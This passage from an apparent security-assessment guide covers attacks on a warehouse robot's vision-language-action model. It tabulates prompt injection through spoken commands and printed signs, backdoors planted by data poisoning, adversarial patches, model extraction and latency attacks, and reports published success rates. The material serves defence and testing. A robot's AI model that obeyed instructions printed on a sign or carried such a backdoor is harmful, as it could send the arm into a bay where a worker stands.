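An energy-latency attack, which makes a model compute for unusually long, needs only black-box access. The attacker may use a short text that triggers a lot of computation, such as an instruction that sends a language model into a loop. The attack slows a chatbot's replies and increases the bill. When the target is a robot, its surroundings can also change during the delay, so the action the model chooses may be out of date.

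If an action chunk arrives one second late, a worker walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved 1.4 metres since the last image, so the arm may move into a space that was empty in that image. The arm might also keep moving while it waits. If its controller repeats the last speed command, a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres without a new image, compared with about 6.5 centimetres during a normal chunk.

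An average delay can hide rare long pauses. If 999 decisions take 70 milliseconds each and one takes three seconds, the average is about 73 milliseconds. At one decision every 0.13 seconds, the three-second pause would recur roughly every two minutes. Chepuri and Srivastava similarly note that rare long pauses in their own checks can harm control even when the average delay is small. They recommend reporting the delays that only the slowest 5% and 1% of decisions exceed.

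Instructions can also slow a robot without being designed to do so. Zhang and colleagues found that, in completed trials with no obstacles and no defence, misleading text raised the average number of steps from 7 to 16 and the number of tokens (words or word fragments) GPT-4o processed from about 8,000 to 20,000. With the defence, the robot needed 11 steps and about 13,500 tokens under attack. Defences also take time, since the defended robot processed more text than the undefended one when there was no attack.

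A VLA model with a fixed number of inputs and outputs takes nearly the same time for every image, so this attack can do little to slow it. Models that write out their reasoning before acting are more vulnerable, because an attacker may be able to make the reasoning longer. The warehouse robot's maker can cap the length of an instruction and add a timer outside the model that brings the arm to a controlled stop when a chunk is late. An attacker could still halt the work by causing delays that trigger the timer, as with the images that freeze a robot.

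### The warehouse robot's command and query rows

| Threat | Class | Access and knowledge | Possible effect | Evidence | Defence and its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker talks the arm into a forbidden movement | Direct prompting, NISTAML.018 | Earshot or a server account | Arm throws a carton or strikes someone | High success on language-controlled robots in 2024; none for this robot | Limits on speed and reach outside the model; harmful movements within the limits remain possible |
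| Stranger gives a spoken command | Prompt injection, NISTAML.018 | Earshot | Arm goes to the wrong bay or stops | None for this robot | Speaker authentication; imitation, and anyone can still say "stop" |
| Written sign in view | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015; perhaps also evasion | Sign in view; the task and a similar model | Arm follows the sign instead of the job | 42% to 93% of photographs from a small vehicle; no test on an arm | Bay set only by the fleet server, with a check on the arm's target; depends on the position estimate |
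| Worker relays a false label | Indirect prompt injection, through a person | A carton delivered to the warehouse | Arm reaches into a bay where someone is working | None; follows from the robot's design | Comparison with stock records; fails if the records are wrong too |
| Intruder rewrites a job | Prompt injection, after an ordinary intrusion | A fleet server account | Any movement that a job can request | Tests on language models, not on this robot | Account security and signed jobs; a stolen account with signing rights defeats both |
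| Outsider copies the fine-tuned model | Model extraction, NISTAML.031 | Camera images and joint positions, or many queries | A competitor's copy, or better-designed patches | None for this robot | Encrypted and restricted recordings; query limits only slow the attacker |
| Outsider identifies or recovers training records | Membership inference, NISTAML.033; reconstruction, NISTAML.032 | Usually the model or its probabilities | Exposes people or places in the recordings | Other kinds of model; VLALeaks for membership | Differential privacy; may reduce accuracy |
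| Input delays the next movement | Energy-latency, NISTAML.014 | Earshot or a server account | Arm acts on an old image or stops under load | Other kinds of model | Length cap and timer; the attacker can still stop the work |

The best first change is probably to let only the fleet server set the bay. This would counter the sign and the stranger's command, and the worker with the false label would have to go through the stock records. It would also make the server a more attractive target, because an intruder with an account there could send the arm to any bay and still pass the check on the arm's target.

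## Checking which standard security controls cover the learned components

The fleet server is ordinary IT equipment, and the warehouse company's IT department knows how to protect it by restricting accounts, installing updates and reading logs. Whether these measures also protect the VLA model depends on the assumptions behind each one. A password check, for example, works only against attackers who need a password. The assessor therefore goes through the standard controls one at a time to fill in the register's controls column.

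### Asset inventory and access control

An asset inventory lists what a company owns and which version of each item it runs, so that security teams can find items with known flaws. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues give the example of a scanner that recognises that a web server runs Apache 2.2.31, looks up the known flaws in that version and recommends a newer one. This works only if the scanner can read the product's name and version. Spring and colleagues doubt that it will work for trained models, because manufacturers rarely disclose which model a product contains or which algorithm trained it. They expect security teams to enter most of this information by hand.

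For the warehouse robot, the inventory should list the original weights, the LoRA parameters, the data set and the speech recogniser separately. Each needs a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the publisher later announces that a release contained a backdoor, the company can use the hashes to check quickly whether its robot uses that release. The maker also needs an inventory of its training systems, since MITRE lists model registries, experiment trackers and training pipelines among the places an intruder may move to next. An inventory doesn't stop an attack by itself, and it doesn't cover inputs the robot encounters while working, such as a sheet of paper that a visitor brings.

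Access control works only when the attacker lacks a permission they need, such as an outsider who wants to rewrite jobs, replace the weights or download recordings. It doesn't stop an operator who is allowed to record demonstrations from recording harmful ones, or a visitor from misleading the robot's camera with a printed sheet, which requires no account. Locked doors and visitor badges keep some people out of the aisle, but a printed pattern can still come in on a supplier's carton.

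Many studies of altered images limit the attacker to small changes, such as 4/255 per colour value. Spring and colleagues point out that file permissions are usually all or nothing, so an intruder who can alter an image slightly can also replace it completely. Keeping intruders out of the main computer therefore protects the camera data better than training the model to tolerate small changes.

### Encryption, authentication and code signing

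Encryption protects data from attackers between the two ends of a connection, but it depends on both ends being trustworthy. On the warehouse robot, it protects the jobs, logs and recordings sent over Wi-Fi, including camera images that a competitor could use to copy the fine-tuned model.

Authentication confirms which person or device sent a message. A camera could authenticate every image it takes, which would stop an intruder from swapping images on their way to a model elsewhere. But the camera would also authenticate an image of an altered sign, because the image came from that camera.

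Code signing relies on the signer having checked the file, so a valid signature can't rule out a backdoor from training. But a robot that refuses unsigned files would not load a stranger's model file that contains malicious code. Some model file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run a program when software loads the file, and MITRE's catalogue covers malicious code embedded in AI files. A team focused on the model's behaviour might overlook this attack.

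### Input validation

Input validation depends on being able to write a rule that separates acceptable inputs from unacceptable ones. For example, a Wi-Fi passphrase normally has 8 to 63 characters, so a length check would probably have prevented the 2026 flaw involving overlong passwords in Unitree's Wi-Fi set-up.

No such rule exists for the content of a camera image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, and an image containing an adversarial patch satisfies every format rule. In the course that Mittal and Chen designed, students write programs that examine an image's colours and brightness to decide whether the robot should trust its camera. These checks can catch a dark hall or a lens washed out by a laser, but they can miss a patch with ordinary colours. Text has the same problem. The maker can cap the length of an instruction, but "take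 the carton to bay 13" is a valid sentence whether an operator or an attacker wrote it.

Checking the model's outputs is more promising. OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers, for the gripper's change in position, its rotation and whether it closes. An engineer can write rules for these, such as a maximum speed or a region that the gripper must not leave. The check on the arm's target bay is one such rule, but it can't prevent a harmful movement inside the permitted bay.

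### Monitoring and incident response

Monitoring works only if an attack looks different from normal operation and somebody has time to react. An intruder who logs in at night leaves an unusual log entry, but when a sticker makes the arm move wrongly, the log shows a valid job, a normal-looking image and a movement. The arm can also hit the worker in bay 13 long before anyone reads an alert, so monitoring can at best prevent further collisions.

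Good records help to explain the first incident. The robot could store the last ten minutes of images, instructions, planned movements and joint positions, and save them whenever the arm stops unexpectedly. Staff also need to know that objects can be evidence, because a site manager who peels off a sticker and throws it away may destroy the best clue to what happened.

After an ordinary intrusion, an IT department disconnects the machine, erases it and restores the software from a backup. MITRE notes that attackers who want to keep their access often leave behind poisoned training data or manipulated models. If the department copies the same model file back onto the robot, any backdoor in it returns too. Comparing the file's hash with the maker's value would reveal a file swapped on the robot, but not a model that was already backdoored when the maker released it. The company should therefore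 also keep earlier models to return to.

### The controls against the attack classes

The last control is patching, which means replacing faulty software with a corrected version. It relies on the fault being in identifiable code that the supplier can change without disturbing the rest. This is true of faults in the Bluetooth set-up but not of faults in a VLA model's parameters.

In the table, "yes" means the control stops most attacks of that class when the company applies it properly, and "part" means it blocks only some attack routes. "Late" means it can reveal the attack only after the robot has acted. The ratings are judgements about how each control works, since no experiment has tested all the controls on one robot. Access control here covers accounts and permissions but not physical entry.

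| Control | Software intrusion | Patch or sticker in view | Sensor spoofing | Poisoned demonstrations | Backdoor in supplied weights | Hostile instruction | Copying the model or its data | Delaying input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Part | No | No | Part | Part | No | No | No |
| Access control | Yes | No | No | Part | No | Part | Part | Part |
| Encryption and authentication | Part | No | No | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part |
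| Input validation | Part | No | Part | Part | No | Part | No | Part |
| Code signing | Part | No | No | No | Part | No | No | No |
| Patching | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Monitoring and incident response | Part | Late | Late | Late | Late | Late | Part | Part |

Both "yes" entries are in the software intrusion column. The assessor can now complete the register's entry for the sticker with "no standard control prevents it; check the arm's target bay outside the model".

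The table understates the value of standard controls in one respect. An attacker who uses the Bluetooth flaw to replace the VLA model must first break into the robot's software, so fixing that flaw also prevents this form of model poisoning. The remaining attacks don't require a prior intrusion.

### How a flaw gets a CVE identifier

Patching depends on a system for announcing flaws. A flaw found in a product can receive a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, such as CVE-2025-35027 for the flaw in Unitree's Bluetooth set-up. The identifier lets the finder, the maker and the customers confirm that they mean the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and many of these organisations are the manufacturers themselves.

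A flaw without a CVE identifier may never reach a security team's work list. US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and Spring and colleagues explain that people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. Commercial scanners work in much the same way.

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got identifiers too. Their example was a note from the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and manufacturers handle flaws. The note warns that attackers can make any classifier trained by gradient descent give wrong answers. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its loss, and nearly all neural networks learn this way.

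The CVE rules of the time assigned identifiers for flaws in a shared technique according to whether a secure way to use it existed. Decimal arithmetic on computers has known rounding errors, but programmers know how to handle them, so each careless program got its own identifier. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the rules pointed to a single identifier for the whole technique.

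That identifier would apply to the warehouse robot, a spam filter and a car. The warehouse company would learn from it that its robot has a weakness, but not how serious the weakness is or what to install. No manufacturer would be responsible for a fix, because nobody owns gradient descent. Several of the researchers and their colleagues therefore thought such an issue would fit better as a category of weakness. MITRE already had one, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that don't handle adversarial changes to their input.

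### The CVE rules since August 2026

The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. They forbid an authority to decide a case solely on the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence or machine learning. A flaw in a model can therefore get an identifier if it meets the same conditions as any other flaw. The table applies the rules to the warehouse robot, although an authority could decide differently.

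| Case | What the rules provide | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key in a Bluetooth set-up | A weakness that someone can exploit in a product counts | Identifier |
| Backdoor in published weights | Products that someone modified to become malicious may count | Possibly one identifier for every robot that uses the weights |
| Sticker on a bay sign | Physical attacks should not count unless a feature, claim or policy defends against them | Doubtful |
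| Patch that a patch detector misses | Getting past imperfect detection should not count unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw | Usually none |
| Weakness that separately trained models share | One identifier if the shared function has no secure use; separate ones if this is uncertain | Unclear |

The physical-attack rule may not apply to the sticker, because the examples in the rules are theft, damage and access to a processor, and the visitor touches only a sign. The company could strengthen the case for an identifier by getting the maker to state in writing that the arm reaches only into the bay named in the job. A sticker that sends the arm elsewhere would then violate an explicit claim.

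Under the rules on shared flaws, which were written for software, products with the same vulnerable code share one identifier, and products without common code should get separate ones. The rules don't specify whether a model's weights count as code. If they do, one identifier could cover a backdoor in every robot built on the same weights. Assigning identifiers is harder for an adversarial patch that works against a dozen separately trained models, because those models share the weakness but not the code.

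Other provisions favour the person who reports a flaw. An authority should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and should lean towards assigning one when it can't decide. Once a flaw is public, a maker can't block the process by staying silent. If the responsible authority refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw qualifies and, if it does, have another authority assign the identifier. The CVE Program must consider changing its rules if people agree about a new "Vulnerability-like" issue.

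The CVE Program's recent *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for AI companies that discover large numbers of flaws. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*, OpenAI and Anthropic received temporary permission to assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software. The pilot may well lead to more reports about robots' ordinary software, but it doesn't change how anyone handles a flaw in a model.

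### Telling the right people

Security researchers usually tell a manufacturer about a flaw privately and give it time to prepare a fix before publishing. Spring and colleagues observed that machine learning researchers tend to publish without warning anyone. They often have nobody obvious to warn, since no public list shows which products use which models.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI, adds that one flaw often affects several models or providers. A backdoor in open weights would affect the publisher, every robot maker that downloaded the model and all their customers. If the first public report names a blue mug as the trigger, the warehouse can remove its mugs immediately, but an attacker also learns to bring one. Warning the robot makers privately first would give them time to prepare another model.

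Many companies have no way to receive such a warning. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Vendors with a policy covered flaws in models less consistently than ordinary security flaws. Before buying, the warehouse company should ask the robot's maker where to report a flaw and whether it would accept a report about a printed sheet that misleads the arm.

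### A severity score for the sticker

Security teams often decide what to repair first with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, which Spring and colleagues used, combines the damage an attack does with how easy it is to carry out. It first calculates the combined loss

$$L = 1-(1-c)(1-i)(1-a)$$

where $c$, $i$ and $a$ stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. For a flaw whose effects spread beyond the faulty part, the score is then

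$$\mathrm{Impact}=7.52\,(L-0.029)-3.25\,(L-0.02)^{15}$$

$$\mathrm{Ease}=8.22\cdot v\cdot k\cdot p\cdot u$$

$$\mathrm{Score}=\min\big(10,\;1.08\,(\mathrm{Impact}+\mathrm{Ease})\big)$$

rounded up to one decimal place. The four factors in the second line are the attacker's route ($v$), the attack's complexity ($k$), the permissions it needs ($p$) and whether a user has to do something ($u$). Easier attacks have larger values.

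Spring and colleagues used CVSS to score the gradient descent flaw for the worst case that seemed reasonable, a remote attack on a car's autopilot. They assumed that the attack came over a network (0.85), had low complexity (0.77), and needed no permissions (0.85) or user action (0.85). These values give an ease of 3.89, and high losses of integrity and availability give an impact of 5.76. The formula then gives 10.4, which is capped at the maximum score of 10.0. They thought this score was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS doesn't suit such flaws.

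If an assessor scores the same weakness as a sticker attack in the warehouse, with physical contact required (0.20) and high complexity (0.44), the ease falls to 0.52 and the score to 6.8. CVSS rates 10.0 as "critical" and 6.8 as "medium", so a company that repairs only high and critical flaws would not repair this one. Even the physical rating is debatable, because physical contact in the standard means contact with the vulnerable part, and the visitor touches only a sign.

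CVSS also doesn't record how often an attack succeeds. *FLARE-AI* points out that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. The arm in the printed-patch experiment often failed even with no patch in view, so a single failure doesn't show that an attack took place. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for rating the risks of AI systems, cites research showing that CVSS works poorly when a system's behaviour varies or changes over time. A score for one version of the VLA model may not hold for the next.

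*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes a broader objection to CVSS, which rates individual vulnerabilities. Many of a robot's threats come from its design, such as an arm that keeps moving when the wheels stop. CVSS 3.1 also has no metric for injury. Version 4.0, published in 2023, lets a scorer record a danger to people, which helps a robot's owner but doesn't solve the other problems. The register should therefore keep the measured success rate and the possible injury in separate columns beside any CVSS score.

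### Why retraining is not a patch

A patch for Unitree's Wi-Fi set-up would change a few lines of a script to reject commands hidden in a network name. A tester could send the old malicious input, see it fail, and be fairly sure that the arm still moves as before. Spring and colleagues call this a fix because it removes the vulnerable code. Retiring the system also counts as a fix, whereas a mitigation only makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful.

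Retraining a VLA model changes parameters that every movement depends on, rather than removing a faulty line of code. The arm may then have trouble with a carton that it picked up reliably before, so the maker has to repeat the acceptance test for the whole range of tasks after every retraining.

Retraining may also leave much of the weakness in place. Adversarial training barely helped OpenVLA resist a new kind of adversarial patch, and the backdoor that Huang and colleagues planted mostly survived further training on clean data.

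Such results don't fit into a CVE record, which should name the versions that contain a fix. For the retrained model, one could accurately write only that it fails less often under one kind of adversarial patch. The CVE rules let an authority treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new flaw, so a model that improves a little with each retraining could accumulate many identifiers.

It might help to define the security policy as an error rate. Spring and colleagues suggest this for classifiers, though they warn that security analysts find such policies hard to reason about. The robot's maker could promise that the arm will reach into a wrong bay at most once in 10,000 picks, even with altered signs in view. An attack that raises the rate to one in ten would break the promise, and a retrained model would count as fixed only if it met the limit.

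Until tests show that retraining is a fix, the warehouse company should treat it as a mitigation and keep the check on the target bay running. Switching to another publisher's model is closer to a fix for a backdoor, because it replaces the weights that contain the backdoor.

### Defences without proofs

Even with more testing, no one can guarantee that a retrained model is secure. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography relies on.

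A typical proof in cryptography shows that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently:

$$\Pr[\text{attacker breaks the scheme}] \le \Pr[\text{similar effort solves the hard problem}] + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny allowance. The statement covers every attacker with a given amount of computing power, including those whose methods nobody has invented yet. It depends on the assumption that the problem is hard, but thousands of people have tested that assumption.

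For a VLA model, researchers have only the results of the attacks they tried, and those give a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve:

$$\max_{A\,\in\,\text{attacks tested}} \mathrm{ASR}(A) \;\le\; \max_{A\,\in\,\text{all attacks}} \mathrm{ASR}(A)$$

Spring and colleagues noted in 2020 that most advice on defending models had quickly proved inadequate. In Yin and Zhang's tests of adversarial training, one new attack raised the failure rate by almost 30 percentage points, which shows how far defences can lag behind attacks. A certified patch defence is a partial exception, but its guarantee covers only patches up to a stated size.

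Software engineers also gain confidence in a program through static analysis, which examines the code without running it, and formal verification, which proves that the program meets its specification. Khlaaf argues that these methods don't carry over to trained models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Both methods still make sense for the small programs around the model, such as the check on the target bay.

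Proving a cipher secure doesn't guarantee a secure product. A sound cipher wouldn't have protected Unitree's robots, because every robot across several models contained the same key. But the company can correct this mistake with methods that engineers understand well.

### Whether conventional flaws should come first

Security engineers can reasonably argue that a robot's owner should spend the budget on fixing conventional flaws. Researchers took over the MiR-100 through default passwords, the Jeep through unsigned code and the Unitree robots mainly through poor key handling and unchecked inputs, while the published attacks on traffic signs mostly failed on commercial cars. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that published attacks on machine learning tend to ignore real difficulties, such as getting access, changing light and redundant sensors. Even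 faults around a model can be ordinary. Khlaaf cites a case in which a "Not a Number" (undefined result) error in the code caused uncontrolled acceleration.

The incidents are weaker evidence for this argument than they seem. Researchers carried out all three takeovers, so the cases show what experts looked for and found, but are little evidence of what criminals do. The public record also underrepresents attacks on learned components, such as misleading stickers, because they usually don't get CVE identifiers the way shared keys do. Conventional flaws would therefore dominate a count of catalogue entries even if both kinds were equally common.

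People who want separate controls for learned components can cite MITRE's maturity labels. Evade AI Model and Acquire Public AI Artifacts both have the highest label, Realized. The second technique includes the first step of the sticker attack, obtaining a public model. The case of the man with the wig also shows that criminals deceive trained models for money. But the physical steps of the sticker attack are labeled only Demonstrated, and the recorded incidents behind the higher labels don't involve robots. The labels show that attacks on learned components are a practical problem, but they don't yet show that anyone outside a laboratory has attacked a robot this way.

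Cunningham and Dotter wrote in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (May 2026) that traditional security models "remain essential" but miss some of the attack paths that AI creates. They also announced a filter that sorts MITRE's techniques by maturity. A warehouse company that filtered for the maturity level Realized would not see the technique Physical Environment Access, although an 18-centimetre printed sheet stopped a real robot arm from doing most of its work.

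Conventional controls should come first against someone in the car park with a laptop, because they are cheap and known to work. They do almost nothing against a visitor with a printed sheet or a supplier with a false label, so spending more on them to stop these people would be a waste. The most useful measures against the visitor and the supplier are also cheap. A small program can check the target bay, and a setting can stop spoken commands from changing it. The company can afford both sets of measures and should put them in place before paying for specialised training to make the model more robust.

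### What security staff know and do

How well a company does this check depends on its staff, and most of the evidence about them is old. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Spring and colleagues credit Kumar's group with finding a gap in how companies track, score and respond to flaws in these systems.

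The Mississippi State University surveys of August 2021 and 2022 suggest that new graduates would not soon close that gap. Of the fourth-year computer science students who answered, 96% knew of no defence for a robot's AI, and 90% didn't believe they could check their own models for exploitable weaknesses. The figures come from one university, without sample sizes, and predate the spread of chatbots, which has since made at least prompt injection widely known.

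The 2025 study of 264 vendors is more recent, but it examines published policies, so it shows what companies promise rather than what their staff can do. It found that vendors clarified how to report AI flaws only after academic work and real incidents had drawn attention to those flaws. Together, the three sources suggest that practice lags behind research, but none measures the skills of the people who look after robots today.

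The warehouse company can test its own staff by having them fill in the ratings on a blank copy of the table of controls. Anyone who answers "yes" when asked whether encryption protects against the sticker needs training before assessing the robot. The training needn't be expensive, since Mittal and Chen's course uses a small, camera-equipped wheeled robot that costs about $170. In one exercise, students watch the robot's obstacle detection get worse as the light changes, then try to fool it with a transparent object or a picture of an obstacle.

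### General guidance on AI security

Four recent documents extend standard security practice to AI, and they differ in how binding and how finished they are.

| Document | What it adds | Status | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's control overlays for AI systems | Adapts NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI | Concept paper in August 2025, with overlays to follow | No separate use case in the concept paper |
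| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI | Preliminary draft in December 2025 | General; not specific to robots |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, from design to end of life | European standard, announced in January 2026 | General; not specific to robots |
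| ISO/IEC 27090 | Gives guidance on security threats to AI systems | Draft in 2025 | General; not specific to robots |

Drafts change, so an assessor should look up the current edition before citing one. NIST's concept paper proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The warehouse robot resembles several but matches none exactly, because it outputs movements. The ETSI requirements are the easiest to use in a contract, since a buyer can ask the maker to show how it meets each one.

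Meeting such a standard wouldn't show that the arm resists an attack using a printed, patterned sheet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) note that governance standards can require a company to check a model's robustness but provide no direct technical assurance of it. The maker could keep a complete inventory, sign every file and document each training run without anyone testing the robot with such a sheet.

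## Testing the learned components and judging the results

A company that wants to test its robot by having someone attack it usually orders a penetration test. The tester acts as an intruder and looks for a way to gain unauthorized access, such as using the Bluetooth interface from the car park to get root access on the main computer. The robot fails if the tester finds even one way in. The tester records the steps so that the maker can repeat them, fix the flaw and check that they no longer work.

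A test of a learned component estimates how often an attacker can make it fail and how bad the failures are. The VLA model sometimes drops a carton even without an attack, so one dropped carton during an attack proves little. The tester has to run many picks with the attack and many without it, and the result is a failure rate rather than an attack path.

The warehouse robot could pass a penetration test and still be easy to mislead. Suppose the maker has switched off Bluetooth, replaced the keys and closed the service ports, and a skilled tester correctly reports after two weeks that there is no way in. A patterned sheet beside the rack could still make the arm miss half its picks. The tester had no reason to try the sheet, because it gives nobody access to anything. Conversely, a model that ignores every such sheet is little help if an intruder can replace it over Wi-Fi. The company needs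 both a penetration test and a test of whether the model can be misled, and it should check which one a contractor is offering.

### Fixing the attacker and the harm in advance

Before the first trial, the assessor should write down what the attacker knows, what they can change and how many attempts they get. Otherwise, a failed attack may only mean that the tester gave up early. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI programs that operate web browsers, is a good model. Its attacker may change a pop-up and the look of certain web pages, and may query the defended program for up to ten rounds, but may not change the user's task, the model's weights or the defence. For the sheet in the warehouse, the attacker might have the public weights, a phone recording made in the aisle and a single visit.

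The assessor also has to choose a harmful outcome to test for, because a wrong output, such as an arm moving a centimetre to the left of its usual path, is often harmless. Conversely, *Physical AI* points out that a robot can obey every force and speed limit and still carry a cup to a destination the attacker chose. What the model says is also a poor measure. Liu and colleagues cite BadRobot, a study that found a mismatch between what a model refuses in conversation and what the robot then does. For the warehouse robot, a suitable outcome is "the gripper enters a bay that the job does not name". This could injure the worker in bay 13, and a light barrier across each bay can record it without anyone having to judge whether it happened.

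The result applies only to the conditions tested. Khlaaf recommends defining an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. In the warehouse, this would include the lighting, the size of the cartons and the distance from the rack. The assessor can then test at the edges of these conditions, for example at dusk with half the lamps off.

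The model tested must be the one that runs on the robot. Makers often quantise a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on a smaller computer. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can add weaknesses, and they cite work in which a language model seemed harmless at full precision but was harmful once quantised. Testing only the full-precision copy could miss such a problem.

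### From clean baseline to physical robot

Testing starts with a clean baseline, which is the failure rate with no attack. The tester should then repeat the same picks with a harmless stand-in, such as a randomly patterned sheet of the same size in the same place. Suppose the arm enters a wrong bay in 6 of 200 picks with nothing in view, in 14 of 200 with the random sheet and in 60 of 200 with the designed one. The attack succeeded in 30% of picks by a simple count, but its design accounts for only 23 percentage points:

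$$\frac{60}{200}-\frac{14}{200}=0.23$$

Any busy poster would cause the other 7 points, which is also useful to know because the company can ban posters near the racks.

The tester next runs known attacks. Researchers have published the code for many of them, so they are easy to run and quickly expose a fragile model. If the arm resists them all, it may still be vulnerable to other attacks, because the maker may have trained the model on exactly the ones tested.

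The tester therefore continues with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. The maker gives the tester a description of the defence, and ideally its code, and the tester looks for an attack that defeats both the model and the defence. For example, the check on the arm's target bay depends on the robot's position estimate, so an adaptive tester would also try to shift that estimate.

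Finally, the tester repeats the most serious cases on the physical robot, with a dummy in place of the worker, light cartons and a colleague at the emergency stop. Physical trials are slow, so studies differ widely in how many they include. Wang, Han and colleagues ran 50 per condition with their printed patch, and Yin and Zhang report 2,000 in all. Fifty trials were plenty to show that task success fell from 72% to 12%, but would be far too few to show that a rare and dangerous movement never happens.

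### AttackVLA and the LIBERO tasks

Most current tests of VLA models use LIBERO's simulated tasks, generally in four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial tests whether the robot can locate things, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot should achieve, and Long (also called LIBERO-10) contains tasks with many steps. The score is the share of runs in which the robot completes its task. Security researchers are borrowing LIBERO, which was designed to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks.

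In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the four suites to compare attacks that other researchers had mostly tried on one model, OpenVLA. They added SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a variant of π0, and repeated three of the attacks on a physical Franka arm. They also introduced a backdoor, BackdoorVLA, which they planted by poisoning 4% of the training data. The table shows some of the average success rates.

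| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast | Physical arm, π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMA, an adversarial patch | The task fails | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% | 42.5% |
| RoboGCG, altered instructions | The arm stays still | 79.1% | 6.9% | 0% | Not tested |
| TabVLA, a backdoor with a visual trigger | The arm stays still | 97.0% | 73.8% | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| BackdoorVLA, with an object and a phrase as triggers | The arm carries out the attacker's sequence | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% | 50.0% |

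Tests on OpenVLA alone would make RoboGCG look alarming, but it never worked on π0-fast. The researchers attribute such differences to how each model encodes its actions. The warehouse company therefore can't apply another model's figures to its own.

The patch results have a weakness that the table hides. For attacks meant to spoil a task, the success rate is simply

$$\mathrm{ASR}_u = 1-\mathrm{SR}$$

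where SR is the share of tasks the robot completes under attack. Tasks that the robot would have failed anyway count as successes for the attacker. A patch attack called UADA, for instance, scored 82.8% against SpatialVLA on the long tasks. But the backdoored versions of SpatialVLA in the same paper completed only 14% to 23% of those tasks with no trigger present, so they failed 77% to 86% of the time with nobody attacking them. An untampered SpatialVLA may do better, which makes the comparison rough, but a score near 80% could evidently arise without any attack.

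The physical result for the patch is doubtful for the same reason. The arm failed 42.5% of its tasks with the patch in view, while the backdoored model on that arm failed 40% of normal tasks with no trigger. Even if all 200 of the study's physical trials had tested the patch, the 95% range around 42.5% would run from about 36% to 49%, which includes 40%. An untampered model might fail less often, in which case the patch did have an effect. Measuring that model's failure rate without the patch would settle the matter. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell the attack's failures from the model's own and call for more refined evaluation.

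BackdoorVLA's 50% is much stronger evidence, because an arm told to put a cup on a plate doesn't put fried chicken in a rubbish bin by accident.

### What the simulation leaves out

A patch in a simulator has perfect colours and lies perfectly flat. According to Liu and colleagues, a physical attack has to cope with viewing angle, distance, lighting, objects that block the view, and movement of the robot and its surroundings. *AttackVLA* describes its physical results as lower than its simulated ones, but on π0-fast, the model used for both, only TabVLA's success rate fell, from 94% to 20%. The patch's rate rose from 24.8% to 42.5%, and BackdoorVLA's stayed about the same. The physical tasks and triggers were different, so these aren't like-for-like comparisons, but they don't support treating a simulated rate as an upper or lower limit on the physical one.

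LIBERO's score also doesn't measure how severe a failure is. A run counts as one failure whether the arm stops above the table or sweeps through the place where a colleague would be standing. The assessor could add a forbidden region to the same simulator and record how often the gripper enters it.

Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field often can't be compared, because researchers start from different assumptions and use different methods. LIBERO's common set of tasks only partly solves this problem. Huang and colleagues took the clean success rates in their main comparison from other publications, and they note that the test protocols may differ. A gap of two or three percentage points between a clean and a backdoored model may therefore come from a difference in protocol.

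### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose the tester puts one sticker on the sign for bay 12, runs 300 picks, and the arm never enters a wrong bay. The true success rate $p$ of this attack could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

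or about 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. With 50 trials the limit is about 6%.

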